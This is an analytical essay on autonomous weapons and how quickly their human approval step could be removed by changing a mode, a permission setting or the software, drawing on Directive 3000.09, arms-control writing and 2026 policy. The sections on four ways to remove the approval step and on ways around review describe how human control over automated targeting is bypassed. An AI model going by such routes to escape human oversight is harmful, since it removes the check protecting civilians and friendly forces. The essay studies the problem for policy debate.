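# Weapons whose human control can be switched off in software, and how quickly that control could be abandoned

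## How one weapon can have both a human-controlled and an independent mode

Once a person has activated an autonomous weapon, it selects and engages targets (uses force against them) without further human intervention. Many other weapons search an area, pick out an object, track it and aim, then wait for a person to approve the attack. Some have to wait because they carry nothing that could take the person's place, while others could attack without approval but are not permitted to. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* pointed out in July 2026 that some weapons can now operate fully autonomously and are semi-autonomous in the field only because of doctrine and policy.

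If only a rule or a setting keeps such a weapon under human control, changing that rule or setting could let it operate independently, perhaps quickly. How soon this could happen depends a good deal on which part of the weapon's operation involves a person.

### The steps of an engagement

Armed forces divide an attack into a sequence of steps, often called a "kill chain". American and NATO doctrine has a version with six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. A finer division into eight steps shows the person's role more clearly. The example here is an invented weapon, a small drone with a camera, a warhead, an onboard computer and a radio link to an operator some kilometres away. Its software recognises military vehicles.

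The drone first searches by flying back and forth over an area someone has assigned to it. It detects something when a patch of the camera image stands out from its surroundings. To classify the patch, the software compares it with stored patterns and produces a label, such as "armoured vehicle", and a score for how good the match is. Article 36, which works on autonomous weapons policy, calls such a pattern a "target profile" and stresses how much it simplifies, because the machine registers matching sensor data without understanding the object or person behind them. A tractor with the right outline may also match. Next, the drone tracks the vehicle, keeping it in view while both move. If the picture shows three vehicles, the software ranks them and so chooses one.

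The next step is approval. The drone circles, transmits a picture and waits for the operator to press "approve" or "reject". If the operator approves, the drone dives at the vehicle, which is the firing step for this kind of weapon. Finally, someone assesses the result from the last frames of video or from a second drone.

The operator approves or rejects a single proposed target, and everything after approval runs automatically. The judgment involved in that step can vary widely. Sari (2026), in a working paper on target selection, divides the legal duty to verify a target into four elements: gathering information, assessing its reliability, determining the object's legal status, and establishing which particular object or person the attack is against. An operator who studies the picture for twenty seconds and compares it with a map of friendly positions may be doing all four, but one who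 approves every picture as it arrives is doing none of them, and the drone would attack much the same things without that operator. Two armies could therefore own the same drone and rely on the operator's approval to very different degrees.

Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* explains that if an operator picks the target before launch, the attacker can complete all four elements before deploying the weapon. But Sari argues that if the weapon has to find its own target, nobody can fully meet the duty when activating it, because nobody yet knows which object it will attack.

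### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe how much control a person has over a weapon's attacks. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks a target only after a person has approved that attack. With a human on the loop, it attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, it attacks by itself and nobody can step in. If the operator does nothing, a weapon with a human in the loop does not attack, while one with a human on the loop does.

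If the invented drone no longer needs the operator's approval to attack but keeps its radio link and a stop button, the operator is on the loop. If the enemy then jams the link, the operator is out of the loop, even though nobody has changed a setting. Having too little time to react has much the same effect. An operator watching six drones, each of which dives two seconds after choosing a vehicle, has very little chance to use the stop button.

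These phrases are terms of public and academic debate, and official policy was slow to adopt them. Before the Pentagon reissued its main policy on autonomous weapons in 2023, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted that "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy and that no rule required it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report of June 2026, described a revised American targeting doctrine that does use the phrase, contrasting today's "human in the loop" systems with future ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". This is roughly a move from in the loop to on the loop. A Pentagon official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", but did not specify which decisions are critical, so it is unclear whether the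 human approves each target or only the launch.

### What American policy counts as autonomous

Most of this debate relies on definitions from US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which took effect in November 2012 (Department of Defense, *DoDD 3000.09*, 2012) and was reissued in January 2023. According to the department's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, the directive is meant to reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the original, set out the new text with commentary in *NOTEWORTHY* (2023).

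The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". A semi-autonomous weapon "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons are a subset of autonomous weapons that let operators intervene and end an engagement. Just Security matches "in the loop" roughly to semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to operator-supervised ones. The wording has barely changed since 2012. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the new definition of an autonomous weapon drops the word "human" before "operator" but then defines an operator as a person.

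One of the two main definitions concerns what a weapon can do, and the other concerns what somebody intends it to do. A drone that can attack alone, but whose owner intends it to wait for approval, seems to satisfy both. The 2023 text partly resolves this overlap. For senior officials' review, it counts a weapon with both kinds of mode as autonomous, and a weapon is semi-autonomous only if it has no mode in which it is "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". On a plain reading, this rule still does not cover a weapon that has every necessary function on board but no declared mode that uses them together.

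Mark Gubrud (2015), arguing for a treaty in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, had criticised this weakness in the 2012 version of the directive. He argued that it lets a semi-autonomous weapon have every technical capability of a fully autonomous one except target selection. The weapon may seek, detect, identify and rank targets, and engage them with gunfire or a homing missile. A person must still select the target, which the 2012 directive described merely as determining that a given target or group is the one to engage. Gubrud argued that this could mean a commander's considered decision or just a human answering "Go" when a machine reports that it has found some targets. He called weapons of the latter kind "nearly autonomous" and concluded that they "could be readily modified to not need that signal."

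Gubrud's example was the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile, an American weapon that can search for an enemy fleet, identify one ship in it and plan its approach without human contact. The Pentagon classified it as semi-autonomous. Gubrud wanted to replace the two classes with an operational test, "autonomy without mystery", under which any weapon that operates without further human intervention counts as autonomous, whatever its makers intended.

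Scharre and Michael Horowitz, whom Gubrud describes as prominent advocates of autonomous weapons, replied that the test is whether a human has decided on the targets. They also pointed to a Second World War torpedo that homed in on propeller noise. If homing weapons are autonomous, then autonomous weapons are eighty years old and the alarm about them is hard to explain. This is a strong argument against using the word "autonomous" so broadly. It does not address the claim about modification, because a torpedo already in the water has no approval step to remove.

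The 2023 directive resolved one of Gubrud's questions by clarifying that a "specific target group" is a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, not a type of tank. Scharre considers this the most significant clarification in the document. Hard cases remain. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, and the definition does not settle whether the swarm may hunt them one by one.

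The directive's text may soon change again. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days. That deadline has passed, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published an update as of early October 2026. A Senate committee has also drafted a law that would elaborate on the directive's central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment". The phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

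Gubrud's article offers no engineering case for the word "readily", and how readily human control could be abandoned probably varies from weapon to weapon. *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a 2016 Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, offers a better starting point than assigning a weapon to either class. It describes a weapon as occupying "a range rather than a point" on the scale of autonomy. The weapon takes a definite place on that scale only when people set it in motion with a particular target description and particular limits. The briefing therefore warns lawmakers against judging autonomy platform by platform. To assess a given weapon, one needs to know how wide its range is and who can move it from one end to the other.

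### Four ways to remove the approval step

A mode is a setting that determines which steps a weapon takes by itself and which need a person's approval. Changing the mode is the simplest way to remove the approval step. There are three other ways, and they differ in who can carry them out and what they require.

| Change | Who makes it | What it needs | Weapons it reaches at once |
|---|---|---|---|
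| Picking another mode | An operator | A mode that the developer has built and left open | Those under that operator's control |
| Altering a configuration or permission | A commander, directly or through staff | Authority over the setting, and a function already in the software | A unit, or a whole force |
| Issuing new software | A developer | The existing code, people who know it, and a way to load the new version | Every weapon that receives the new version |
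| Adding a computer or sensor | A workshop | Parts, tools and access to each weapon | One at a time |

Suppose first that the invented drone's control screen offers two modes. In one, the drone waits for approval before attacking, and in the other it attacks whichever vehicle its software ranks first. An operator who is about to lose the radio link, or who has too many pictures to review in time, can switch modes with a tap. The drone searches, detects, classifies, tracks and chooses as before, but then dives without waiting for approval. Operators may be ordered and trained not to switch, but nothing in the drone prevents it. Some air-defence weapons, including the American Aegis and Patriot, have long had modes with different levels of autonomy.

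The independent mode can also be hidden from the operator without changing the software. It sits behind a permission that headquarters controls, or in a mission file that staff load before each flight. The same file sets the search area, the hours, the types of vehicle that count and the match score at which the software reports a target. Gubrud notes that this score can never be set at certainty, because the weapon would then never hit anything. A commander can change the permission and remove the approval step for the whole unit. A less visible method is to keep the approval button but widen what one press covers. One press might approve an attack on a single vehicle one day, and on any armoured vehicle in the valley until dusk the next. A person still presses "approve", but the drone now selects the targets. The 2023 definition of a specific target group excludes this from the semi-autonomous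 class, but the definition does not technically prevent the drone from being used this way.

In a third version of the drone, the software cannot proceed without a person's approval. It can already recognize, track and rank targets and steer the drone, but a developer would have to write code that lets these functions continue without approval, then install it on the drones. The new code may be short because the functions already exist. Testing how the drone behaves when nobody is there to reject tractors it has mistaken for targets is likely to take longer, and a state in a hurry might skip it. A developer could also write, test and install the code years in advance and leave it locked. The army that owns the drone would then need only a commander's permission to use it.

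Finally, a cheaper model might run the recognition software on the operator's laptop, with only a camera, an autopilot and a radio on the aircraft. While the radio link holds, new software on the laptop could approve attacks automatically, so the drone would need no new parts. Once the link is lost, the drone could not recognise targets, whatever its settings. To let it attack out of contact, a workshop would have to open up each drone and fit a computer that can run the recognition software on board.

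A weapon is switchable if someone can remove the approval step by changing a setting or installing new software, without new hardware. The first three changes meet that description, but the workshop's does not. Whether a weapon is switchable can depend on the conditions of use, as with the cheap drone, which is switchable near its operator but not behind a jammer.

### Restraint, lead time and warning time

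A restraint is a limit on weapons or their use that a state keeps although it could gain by breaking it. An army observes a restraint if it keeps the approval step on such drones although it would hit more targets without it. Lead time is the time from the decision to abandon a restraint to the first use of what it forbade, or to the first effective use, which may come much later. If a general staff decides on the first of the month to let its drones attack without approval, and one does so on the third, the lead time to first use is two days. If the drones then mistakenly attack farm machinery for four months before a software revision makes them useful, the lead time to effective use is over four months.

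Warning time is measured separately, from the first sign that outsiders can recognise to the first use that the restraint forbade. It may be longer than the lead time, for instance when foreign observers see units practising without the approval step before any government has decided to drop it. There is no warning time if the first recognisable sign is a burnt-out vehicle that no operator chose as a target.

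If a drone's screen offers both modes, an operator can make the technical switch to independent mode with a tap. It is unclear whether a state could, in practice, stop requiring human approval nearly that fast, or how much warning others would get.

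## The view that human control could be removed overnight

Two years before Gubrud wrote that "nearly autonomous" weapons could readily lose their need for a human signal, he and the German physicist Jürgen Altmann described the problem this would pose for a ban on autonomous weapons. They wrote for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who want limits on military robots. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) compares two possible treaties. A ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be easy to police, because inspectors can see that a vehicle has no room for people. A ban on autonomous attack alone, which would leave remotely controlled and semi-autonomous weapons legal, would be much harder to police.

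They gave three reasons for this view. First, some semi-autonomous weapons may need a person only to give the final "go", in which case conversion to full autonomy "could be as simple as throwing a (software) switch". Second, remotely controlled vehicles with good sensors and general-purpose computers might need only new software, provided technology kept improving. Third, because some autonomous weapons would be so valuable, especially swarms sent against an enemy's major weapons, states might secretly prepare options for independent operation in weapons they had declared to be under human control.

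The statement about the switch is conditional. Gubrud and Altmann took the condition from the wording of the 2012 American directive and did not examine an actual weapon. They also expected the most potent autonomous weapons to need extensive testing that would be difficult to hide.

In *Verification Is Possible* (2024), Altmann reported that around 40 countries had armed uncrewed aircraft, and he thought it too late to ban them all. The same aircraft can attack under remote control or on its own, depending only on its control software. Armed forces would probably refuse to let foreigners read that software. Even if they agreed and the inspectors found nothing wrong, the owner could load an altered version soon afterwards. Altmann therefore considered it "virtually impossible" to confirm in advance that a weapon cannot attack autonomously, and proposed checking records of attacks afterwards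 instead. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Washington think tank CNAS, makes the same objection and adds that a state can update software across a whole force far more easily than it can build missiles or enrichment plants.

*Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a viewpoint article in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, describes the difference between a lethal robot and a non-lethal one as "a few lines of code or a switch", which an owner could remove before an inspection or add after it. The phrase is an imperfect fit for the debate about human control, because a robot that fires only when a soldier pulls the trigger is lethal but still under human control. The article is more relevant where it describes lethal autonomy as a set of features that developers could add to many weapons, if not all.

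Noah Tan writes in Just Security that only doctrine and policy keep some weapons semi-autonomous, which makes Gubrud and Altmann's "if" look less hypothetical. His main example is the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. It can recognise and track targets and coordinate with other drones, and Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop. But in a 2023 interview, Anduril's chief executive said an operator makes the final decision on each attack, which puts a human in the loop.

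The example only partly supports the general claim. Tan says the Altius waits for approval because of "system design" as well as operating procedure, so something in the drone itself may also enforce the wait. His evidence is marketing and an interview, and he warns that contractors describe their products in whatever terms win contracts. He also concedes that restrictive policies often come from remaining technical limits, such as the risk of unintended engagements, so an army may require approval because the weapon is not yet good enough to operate without it.

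### The argument in five premises

Put together, these claims form an argument for the overnight view:

1. **The capability exists.** The weapon can already find, choose and attack a target, or could do so with new software.
2. **The approval step is separable.** The weapon's other functions still work without it.
3. **Removing it is cheap.** The change takes little time, labour or money, and no new hardware.
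4. **The change is invisible.** Outsiders cannot see it before the weapon attacks.
5. **War supplies the motive.** A state that is fighting, or expects to fight, gains by making the change.

If all five hold, a state could give up human control of its weapons overnight, and its enemy would find out only from the attacks, if at all. Capability and separability are technical matters that an engineer with access to the weapon could test. Motive is political. Cost and visibility are partly technical and partly political. Rewriting code is a technical job, but somebody has to authorise it. Software is hard to inspect partly because governments will not let inspectors near it.

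Whether weapons can already operate without human control depends on how much they are expected to do. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, published in mid-2026, states that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning a drone that can take a goal and work out the route, the target and the method of attack by itself. The same paper later describes Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. For human control to be removed overnight, a weapon would only have to be able to select and engage targets, which is a lower standard than end-to-end autonomy. Tan points out that the Israeli Harpy drone could detect and attack enemy radars from the early 1990s, and was arguably autonomous by the Pentagon's definition. Radars are easier to detect than tanks under trees because they transmit signals. The capability is therefore over thirty years old for some targets, but may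 still be poor for others.

Whether the approval step can be separated from the rest of the weapon depends on what the operator contributes. Suppose the hypothetical drone's software proposes ten targets, and the operator rejects four because they are tractors. An engineer would call the approval step separable, because the drone can still search, rank targets and dive without it. But without the operator's check, the army would lose four in every ten drones to tractors.

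Removing human control can take very little effort where many weapons take their orders from the same software. CSIS expects that command software, which combines sensor data and assigns targets to drones, will soon select and engage targets without an operator in the loop. If the approval step is in that software, one change could remove the step for every connected drone. The need for official permission may not be a fixed obstacle either, since the White House memorandum of June 2026 ordered a yearly review of the American directive. A government can therefore revise the rules well before a war so that it doesn't have to break them once the war begins.

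The argument that outsiders could not see the change is strongest for software. CNAS notes that a "smart" missile may look exactly like a "dumb" one, and that an observer may be able to see a vehicle's sensors but not the algorithm that uses them. The Pentagon has also revealed little about how it applies the directive to specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Outsiders who do not know a weapon's current status will struggle to notice when it changes.

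Altmann considers speed the strongest motive for removing human control. A remotely controlled weapon loses seconds to communication delay and perhaps minutes to human thought. This hardly matters against a weak enemy, but against an equal one it can mean losing the target or the weapon. CSIS adds two other motives. People are in short supply, and a single small attack drone in Ukraine can occupy three to six of them. Remote control also depends on radio links that an enemy can jam.

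Heavier jamming strengthens the motive to drop human approval, as a rough calculation shows. The calculation assumes that an operator with a working link always finds a real target eventually. A drone that needs approval then hits a real target with probability p, the chance that its link lasts until the operator can approve an attack. A drone that does not need approval hits one with probability q, the chance that the software's first choice is a real target. With light jamming (p = 0.9) and mediocre software (q = 0.6), dropping the approval step reduces hits by a third. If heavier jamming lowers p to 0.3, dropping it doubles them. An enemy can therefore give an army a reason to drop approval even if the software has not improved. The calculation leaves out the civilians and friendly soldiers whom the drone might attack by mistake, and how heavily a government weighs them is a political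 matter.

### Breakout

The fear of a sudden switch resembles an older worry about nuclear weapons. Arms control specialists call a rapid move from a permitted capability to a forbidden weapon or use a "breakout". For uranium enrichment the term has a narrow meaning: breakout time is how long a state would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb if it stopped observing limits. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses a benchmark of 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction, contained in highly enriched uranium. Analysts measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units and estimate:

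breakout time = separative work still needed ÷ separative work the centrifuges can do per year

Making enough 90 per cent enriched uranium for one bomb takes roughly 5,000 units if the state starts from natural uranium, so a plant that can do 5,000 units a year would need about a year. If the state already has enough uranium enriched to 60 per cent, it needs only about 60 more units, and the same plant could in theory finish within a week. On the overnight view, a semi-autonomous weapon is much like that stock of 60 per cent uranium, because its owner has already done nearly all the work and has only a small step left. Breakout estimates also leave out the time needed to turn the material into a usable bomb, much as the lead time to a weapon's first autonomous attack leaves out the time until such attacks are effective.

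Some strategists hoped that the ability to break out quickly could keep the peace. In *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents*, Ford (2010) traces this idea to the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946, an American plan for international control of atomic energy. Its drafters wanted to spread nuclear plants among several countries, so that if one government seized the plants on its soil, others could seize theirs and nobody would gain much. Herman Kahn, a Cold War nuclear strategist, later argued that a state able to rearm quickly makes cheating unprofitable for its rivals. Jonathan Schell, who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, proposed in 1984 that "factory would deter factory" once the bombs were gone.

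In 1997 Michael Mazarr edited a book on what he called virtual nuclear arsenals. Under this arrangement, states would partly dismantle all their nuclear weapons, for instance by taking the warheads off the missiles, but keep the parts. They could then threaten to rebuild a few dozen weapons within days or weeks. An army with drones whose human control can be switched off in software has a similar option, except that it has nothing to reassemble.

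The economist Thomas Schelling thought a world without nuclear weapons would be dangerous. In *A world without nuclear weapons?* (Schelling, 2009), he recalled asking in 1976 whether India "had the bomb". He answered that having the bomb means having a schedule of how many weapons a government could produce and how soon. He compared this to Switzerland, which did not really have an army but could have one tomorrow if it decided today. Similarly, asking how many of a state's weapons could attack without approval after an hour, a week or a year is more informative than asking whether it has autonomous weapons.

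Schelling expected a dozen or so disarmed states to keep "hair-trigger mobilization plans" and lists of one another's nuclear facilities to attack. As war approached, every responsible government would have to assume that the others were about to rearm, and start rearming too. The first to finish a few bombs could use them on its rivals' facilities, or threaten to do so unless they surrendered. He acknowledged that the sides might instead agree to rearm together, up to a minimum deterrent under inspection. In a 2012 paper for Brookings, Michael O'Hanlon wanted any abolition treaty to include clear rules on how major powers might rearm after a violation.

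### The fear of being second

Schelling's reasoning also applies to two armies that face each other with drones whose human approval step can be switched off, even if each would prefer to keep the step as long as the other does. Let L be an army's loss if its rival switches off approval first, and C its loss from switching when the rival had no intention of doing so, which includes mistaken attacks and the end of mutual restraint. Let r be the probability the army gives to its rival switching first. The expected loss is r × L from waiting and (1 − r) × C from switching, so the army does better to switch if r is greater than C ÷ (C + L).

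If being second is four times as bad as switching needlessly, an army would switch once it put the chance of its rival switching above one in five. Even an army that was 75 per cent sure of its rival's restraint would switch. The rival can do the same calculation, and because it knows the other army may switch out of fear, it has reason to raise its own estimate of that chance.

Short lead times make r larger. An army could wait and watch if conversion took a year and involved visible work, but if it takes an hour and leaves no trace, a rival's recent restraint is a poor guide to what it will do next. Altmann describes the same pressure under a treaty without reliable verification, where honest parties have a motive to keep forbidden weapons because they fear that others are doing so. He expects that once one important state deploys autonomous weapons, others will hurry to field systems that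 are likely to violate the laws of war.

But a short lead time also makes L smaller. An army that can follow within an hour is at a disadvantage for only about an hour after it notices the change, which is why Kahn thought quick rearmament would discourage cheating. Most of the loss then depends on how long the army takes to notice and how much the rival can destroy in the meantime. The secrecy of a software change may therefore give armies more reason to switch first than its speed does.

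Schelling recalled that Cold War planners wanted emergency preparations to be either unnoticeable, so as not to alarm the enemy, or so conspicuous that the enemy could see when they were not happening. A software change that removes human approval is unnoticeable, so an army that has kept its approval step has no easy way to show this to a frightened neighbour.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

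The comparison with nuclear breakout makes the problem look easier than it is. Inspectors can weigh the material in an enrichment plant and count its centrifuges, which gives analysts figures for the breakout formula. Software has no comparable quantity to measure. The difference is not absolute, since Schelling thought that enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator. But somebody has to produce that plutonium first, while an army with switchable weapons needs no fissile material.

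The comparison with nuclear weapons also makes the danger look greater, because one autonomous attack has far less effect than one nuclear explosion. Schelling's race is frightening because the first few bombs could decide it. A drone carries the same warhead whether or not a person approves the attack. Removing that approval gives its owner speed, resistance to jamming and the ability to use more drones at once. The value of these advantages depends largely on the size of the force, which the enemy may be able to estimate beforehand. The main exception is swarms that attack major weapon systems, which worried Gubrud and Altmann. If a first wave could destroy most of the other side's launchers and control stations, being second might be disastrous even without nuclear weapons.

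The smaller effect also weakens deterrence. CNAS argues that in wartime, fear of enemy reprisal restrains armies more than legal or moral disapproval does. A nuclear reprisal threatens a state with ruin, but an army already under drone attack may not be much more afraid of drones that attack without human approval. Removing human approval is also easier to reverse than a nuclear strike. If jamming is heavy one night, a commander could drop the approval step for one unit and restore it in the morning. Human control could therefore disappear through many small exceptions, without any government deciding to abandon it.

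## The view that testing, training and authority would slow the change

In their remark about the software switch, Gubrud and Altmann cautioned that potent autonomous weapons would need extensive testing that is hard to hide. That need for testing is also a reason why switching off human control might achieve little. The tests would probably have to run under full autonomous control, though people might supervise them.

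A weapon can fire on its own once the approval step is removed, but a commander planning an attack around it also needs to know roughly how often it will hit the intended target and what else it is likely to hit.

The caveat covers only potent weapons, such as swarms that attack an enemy's major weapons. An army afraid of being second would most want to switch those to autonomous operation first, but doing so without testing would also be its biggest risk. The caveat applies much less to a cheap drone that hunts trucks. It also assumes that the weapons have not yet been tested. No treaty currently bans autonomous weapons, so a state can test them openly in peacetime and then only have to turn off human control when war comes.

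### What else has to work

Recognition software can fail when snow, dusk, camouflage nets or good decoys make the camera's images differ from those its developers tested it on. A larger share of its proposed targets can also be wrong when there are more civilian vehicles around, even if it classifies each vehicle as accurately as before. Suppose the invented drone recognises 90 per cent of military vehicles and mistakes 2 per cent of civilian vehicles for military ones. On a test range with equal numbers of each, about 98 per cent of the vehicles it proposes are military. In a valley with 10 military vehicles and 490 civilian ones, it proposes 9 military vehicles and about 10 civilian ones, so more than half of its proposed targets are civilian. An attentive operator would reject most of those ten, but without an operator the drone would attack them.

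Measuring how often a weapon makes such mistakes takes many trials. If it makes none in n independent trials, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its true error rate is below roughly 3 ÷ n. Showing that fewer than one attack in a hundred is mistaken therefore takes about 300 trials without a mistake, and showing fewer than one in a thousand takes about 3,000. The result applies only to conditions like those tested, so a new season or a new type of decoy may require repeating much of the testing.

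The army also has to stop the drone from attacking friendly forces. An operator can compare the picture with a map of their positions. Software would need that map on board, and the map would start going out of date as soon as the drone lost its link. The army could instead reserve an area for the drones, but every nearby unit would then have to know where the area is and stay out of it. American Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, even though they were expensive air-defence weapons with trained crews.

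Crews would have to learn a different job. An operator who approves attacks needs to judge one picture at a time, while one who only supervises has to know when the software is likely to be wrong and whether there is time to stop it. If nobody can intervene, the staff who prepare the mission file before launch have to make most of the judgments. One drone crew might learn its new role in days, but a whole force and its planners would need longer.

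Rules of engagement, the orders that tell a force when and against whom it may use its weapons, are written for a person to interpret. An operator can follow an order not to attack trucks that are carrying wounded soldiers. Staff would have to turn that order into settings for the independent drone, which may have no setting for it. Lawyers would then have to decide whether using the weapon this way is lawful, and they would have to address Sari's objection that nobody can fully verify a target that the weapon has yet to find. These two delays are probably among the easiest to shorten, since a headquarters can rewrite its orders in an afternoon and press its lawyers for a quick decision.

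Commanders may also want to keep control because they answer for what their weapons hit, and because a drone that attacks too early can give away an ambush. Just Security gives the example of early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American attack drone that could pursue a selected target after losing its link to the operator. Operators still flew it for most of the mission and gave up control only for the final dive. It is hard to tell how much of this caution comes from wanting control and how much from distrusting the software. If it comes mostly from distrust, better software would remove it.

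### What the American directive requires

American policy turns most of these concerns into formal requirements. Suppose an American unit owns the invented drone and wants it to attack without human approval. Under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the reissued Directive 3000.09, that change would make the drone an autonomous weapon. Unless an exemption applied, three senior officials would have to approve it before formal development: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The drone would need a separate approval before it was fielded, or made available for operational use, and the under secretary for acquisition would replace the one for research and engineering in that decision.

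In the first review, the officials check the design, for instance that the weapon will stay within the area and time its commander intended and, if it can't, will stop or ask an operator for input. They also check for test plans and a preliminary legal review. Before the weapon is fielded, they check that it has been tested under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures, that training and doctrine are in place, and that the legal review is complete.

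Later changes bring further requirements.

| What changes | What the directive requires | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithms, missions, targets, environment or expected countermeasures of an approved autonomous weapon, if the difference is substantial enough to fall outside the earlier approval | A new senior review before development and another before fielding | The same senior officials |
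| Anything in the system after its initial operational testing, including software | Appropriate testing to show that critical safety features still work | The director of operational testing |
| An operating state, meaning what the weapon is doing at a given moment | Additional testing of the weapon in that state | The director of operational testing |
| Which operating states can lead to which others | Possibly a new operational test of the whole weapon | The director of operational testing |

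The hypothetical drone has four operating states: searching, tracking, waiting for approval and diving. Removing the approval step may not add a new state, but it lets the drone go straight from tracking to diving. Changing a few lines of code could therefore require new field trials of the whole drone, though the directive leaves that to the testing director's judgment.

The directive also applies to the heads of American combatant commands, which run operations in a region or a specialised field. These commanders must use weapons in line with how the weapons were tested and approved and how their crews were trained. They must also ensure that nobody modifies a weapon to operate outside the exempt categories without senior approval. An operator who switched the drone to an unapproved independent mode would therefore be breaking policy.

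Four categories of weapon need no senior review, though they still need ordinary approval and testing. The first is semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode. The second is supervised autonomous weapons that protect bases or crewed vehicles from sudden or massed attacks, and the third is those that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Both are exempt only if they target equipment and not people. The fourth is autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as electronic jamming, against equipment.

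The exemption for protecting uncrewed vehicles may be broad. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense in 2023 that almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as defending the drone. He imagined an armed robot dog that carries supplies and wanders near enemy tanks. It could fight the tanks without having gone through senior review, as long as it did not target people, although tanks usually have people inside.

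### Ways around the delay

The directive sets no minimum time for a review or a test. In cases of urgent military need, any of the senior officials involved can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review. On paper, testing and a separate legal review would still be required. But the testing standard is flexible. The directive aims to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", and a government under attack may accept more of them.

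The delay caused by senior review can come well before a war. Once a weapon with both human-controlled and independent modes has passed that review, a commander can use the independent mode within the limits of the approval without a new review.

A developer could also write and try out an independent mode before any review, during the science and technology phase. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, told reporters in January 2023 that the directive does not cover this phase, which according to Breaking Defense includes laboratory work, pre-prototypes and field experiments. The directive also requires evidence that developers can reprogram a weapon quickly to correct unintended behaviour, and the same ability would help them remove the approval step.

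Outsiders cannot tell how long a senior review takes. In 2019, seven years after the first version of the directive, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had needed one. The outlet suggested that either no programme had met the conditions for a review or those that did had received waivers. Human Rights Watch reports that in January 2023 an official declined to say whether any weapon had been reviewed since 2019. The review may be a serious obstacle, but there is no public case of it delaying a weapon.

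### The pressure to go faster

The June 2026 White House memorandum that ordered a new version of the directive also directs the national security agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". But it requires rigorous testing and gives officials 120 days to submit standard methods for it. It also sets a 90-day deadline for a plan for an AI test range.

The memorandum also weakens a possible check outside the government. If removing the approval step takes new code, the developer can refuse to write it. The memorandum orders agencies to make sure that no company can block, disable or, without the government's knowledge and approval, materially change an AI system that the armed forces rely on. The AI company Anthropic had already rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded in February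 and March 2026 with what the Arms Control Association calls "unprecedented coercive actions".

Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona and a former Marine, objected to the rushed revision a week after the memorandum. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards and reviews could lead to accidental attacks on American troops, allied forces and civilians in countries that host American bases. Those countries might then restrict American access to bases or airspace. An enemy would therefore have a reason to cause such attacks by manipulating weapons the Pentagon had fielded in haste. This argument should matter even to a government that cares little about foreign civilians, because losing that access would make it harder for the country to fight abroad.

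Gallego asked Hegseth six questions, including how the new directive would prevent friendly fire and whether allies had been briefed on autonomous weapons in or crossing their territory. Horowitz, who had left the Pentagon by then, was less worried about the revision. In *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, he told NOTUS that he trusted the military to prioritise reliability, although he also wanted Congress to put the human role in decisions about force into law. A Senate bill would write some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to share details of its AI safety tests with Congress. That would make the delay harder to remove, because a defense secretary can rewrite a directive but not a statute.

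By early December, three months after the deadline of 3 September 2026, no revised directive appeared to be public, so it is unclear whether retesting and senior review will survive in their present form. The 2023 text still applies unless the department has replaced it without an announcement. That is possible, since the department approved its new targeting doctrine in April without public disclosure, as NDTV reported. The doctrine warns that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems".

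In an October 2026 audit, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed ten officials, each working on a different Pentagon AI project. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects, and the ten in the survey included tools that identify targets automatically. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR report, four of the ten officials told the GAO that their project's requirements did not align with the department's six principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor their project continuously once it was in use. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the projects in operations.

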